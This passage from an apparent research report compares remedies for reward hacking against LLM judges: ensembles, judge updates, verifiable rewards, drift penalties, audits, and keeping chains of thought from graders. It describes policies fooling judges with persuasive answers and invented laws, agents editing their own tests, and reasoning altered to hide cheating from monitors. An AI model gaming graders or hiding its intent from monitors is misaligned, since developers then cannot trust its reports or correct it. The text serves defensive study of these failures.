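Researchers had already tried training against ensembles of reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao and colleagues', but with several small reward models instead of one. Using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not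 just fine-tuned separately, but reward hacking remained. All the members made similar errors, such as overrating answers formatted as lists.

Newer tests with language models as judges support the more cautious view. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the policy learned to fool even a panel that had to agree unanimously. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a panel's members are less independent than the arithmetic requires. A panel helps more against one judge's biases, such as favoring text from its own model family, than against wrong answers that look right to language models in general.

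### Updating the judge or the rubric

If the judge stays fixed, training can continue until the policy finds a weakness in it. Developers can update the judge by retraining it on the policy's recent answers, correctly labeled, or by adding a criterion to the rubric. In the running example, honest attempts earn more than persuasive answers only if the judge accepts fewer than 56% of the persuasive ones.

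Updates to the judge are hard to time. If 1% of answers are in the persuasive style, a sample of 200 will contain about two, which is too few to teach the judge much. When 30% are, the sample will contain about 60, but by then the policy has largely learned the trick. After the judge is updated, the policy may find another one.

Retraining also needs correct labels for the new answers, and the people or models that supply them may be less capable than the policy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that labelling by people delays training. The labels may then describe answers that the policy no longer writes. Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance of working as models improve, because the policy uses its growing ability to write the critiques.

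In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic updated its reward models about once a week with new human comparisons. Kimi K2's developers also kept training its judge. Neither case shows how much reward hacking the updates prevented.

OpenAI also recommends changes to graders. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes written safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their training environment, and for both AI agents and people to review the training data. These recommendations come without a measurement of how well the tuning works.

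Tuning can fail even when a developer knows what to look for, as Liu and colleagues found when they rewrote their gold judge's instructions. A rubric is easier to correct when the fault is specific. For the tenant's letter, a developer could tell the judge to subtract a point for citing any law that doesn't exist, as long as the judge has the real laws to check against.

Updating the judge also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. A falling reward might mean that the policy got worse or that the judge got stricter. A developer can tell the difference by having each new version of the judge regrade the same saved set of answers.

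### Mixing in rewards that a program can check

Fooling the judge earns less if part of the reward comes from a fixed check. Suppose the check counts for a share w of the reward and the judge for the rest. Honest attempts earn 0.6w + 0.56(1 − w), and the persuasive style earns 0.70(1 − w), because it always fails the check. In this example, honest attempts earn more once w is above about 0.19, which is a fairly small share.

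The tenant's letter has no such check, so developers usually mix tasks instead, with a program grading mathematics and a judge grading letters. The arithmetic is the same if the policy behaves the same way on both kinds of task. But a policy can easily distinguish a letter from an equation, so it could learn to solve mathematics accurately while writing letters that are merely persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones was much larger when they trained with true answers than with a judge. The difference was even clearer when they used only a fifth of the training data. The policy trained with the judge had partly learned to fool it, and this may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, because a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical skill applies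 only to some. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that even a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could have a large effect on the policy's behaviour elsewhere.

The check also has to be secure. A coding agent that can edit its own tests can pass them without doing the work, but a judge that reads the whole attempt might catch this.

### Drift penalties and early stopping

A short calculation shows how the KL penalty affects a bad habit. If the policy chooses between two styles and one earns Δ more reward, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of that style by e^(Δ/β). The persuasive style earns 0.14 more than honest attempts. If 1% of the starting model's answers are in that style, the penalty weight β determines how common it becomes:

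| β | Share of answers in the persuasive style |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 25% |
| 0.01 | More than 99% |

A large enough penalty keeps the habit rare. But the penalty depends only on distance, so it would keep a better way of solving problems just as rare if that method also earned 0.14 more. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like stopping training early.

Early stopping has a different limit: choosing when to stop requires trusted labels. When accuracy is near 73%, detecting a 2-point fall between two checkpoints takes about 3,900 labelled answers from each, using a threshold of two standard errors. Detecting a 10-point fall takes about 160. A small set of labels is therefore enough to detect a collapse, but not to locate the peak precisely.

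A developer who notices the decline late can roll the policy back to an earlier checkpoint, but needs evidence about which checkpoint was sound. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the ability to pause and roll back a run among OpenAI's September guidelines.

### Audits by people or a held-out judge

A held-out judge grades samples of the policy's answers but never contributes to the reward. Suppose the training judge accepts 70% of persuasive answers and the held-out judge accepts only 20%, but the two otherwise behave alike. As the policy adopts the persuasive style, the training reward rises from 0.56 to 0.70 and the held-out judge's score falls from 0.56 to 0.20, a growing gap that is a sign of trouble. If the held-out judge also accepted 70%, both scores would rise together and there would be no gap to reveal the problem.

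Three strong judges exposed the weak judge's mistakes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but the policies trained against Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges fooled the gold judge too. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful held-out judge in place of ground truth when extending debate to tasks without answer keys. Liu and colleagues' result is a reason to add human checks to that plan.

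A held-out judge can also lose its independence gradually. If a developer uses it to choose among many checkpoints, prompts and reward formulas, the final choice tends to favour whatever that judge overrates, even though the training algorithm never used its scores. The developer can avoid this by keeping a second judge, or a set of human labels, for one final comparison.

People reading the answers can find problems that don't show up in any score. Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's deception this way. If 1% of answers contain some trick, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

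A reader also has to recognise the trick, and an invented rule about tenancy deposits may look fine to anyone who isn't a lawyer. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. Long tasks are also hard to check, since one attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit its results rather than grade individual answers.

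Outside organisations are starting to do some of this work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints and training data. The team will test, among other claims, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. Apollo will publish a report on training incentives, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

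### Why graders shouldn't see the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see this text, so that models don't learn to evade the systems that monitor it. Without it, however, a judge may miss a trick that the answer hides.

Suppose the policy's reasoning includes the sentence "the judge won't check this law, so I can make one up", and its letter then cites the invented law. A judge that reads both gives a low score. Training can raise the score by removing the invented law from the letter, or by removing only that sentence from the reasoning. In the second case, the letter still cites the invented law, but the clearest evidence of the trick is gone.

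A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings don't affect the reward. Like a held-out judge, the chain of thought stays informative only while the policy isn't trained against it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI measures this monitorability during training and again before deployment.

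The DeepMind debate experiments also kept each player's reasoning private, so the judge and its opponent saw only the visible text. The software penalised reasoning in an invalid format but didn't grade its content.

The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen chains of thought during some of its recent models' training. Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that its accident had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

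Hiding the reasoning also gives the judge less evidence for catching a bad answer. It may not fully protect the reasoning either, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Training it to sound more confident in its answers could also change how it reasons.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it assumes | Evidence | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A critic that trains with the solver | The judge can check an objection that it wouldn't have found | Peak accuracy of 74.7% in mathematics, against 72.6% with the judge alone, and a slower decline in the judge | The critic fools the judge with long or emphatic attacks |
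| Panel of judges or ensemble of reward models | The members make different mistakes | Less overoptimisation in tests with several reward models | An answer that convinces one member often convinces them all |
| Updating the judge or rubric | Someone can correctly label the policy's newest answers | Developers use it, but its separate effect is unclear | The policy learns a trick before the judge has enough examples of it |
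| Mixing in verifiable rewards | Good habits on checked tasks carry over to unchecked ones | Some mixed rewards have worked better than either kind alone | The policy behaves differently where there is no check |
| Drift penalty or early stopping | The policy improves before it starts to exploit the judge | Both limit overoptimisation | Both also limit real improvement, and the best stopping point is invisible without labels |
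| Audit by people or a held-out judge | The auditor notices what the training judge misses | Reading 100 answers exposed a deception that the gold judge had rewarded | The policy's answers can fool the auditor too |
| Hiding the chain of thought from graders | Reasoning stays honest if training doesn't grade it | A plausible mechanism, with little direct measurement | Graders see it by accident, and the judge has less evidence |
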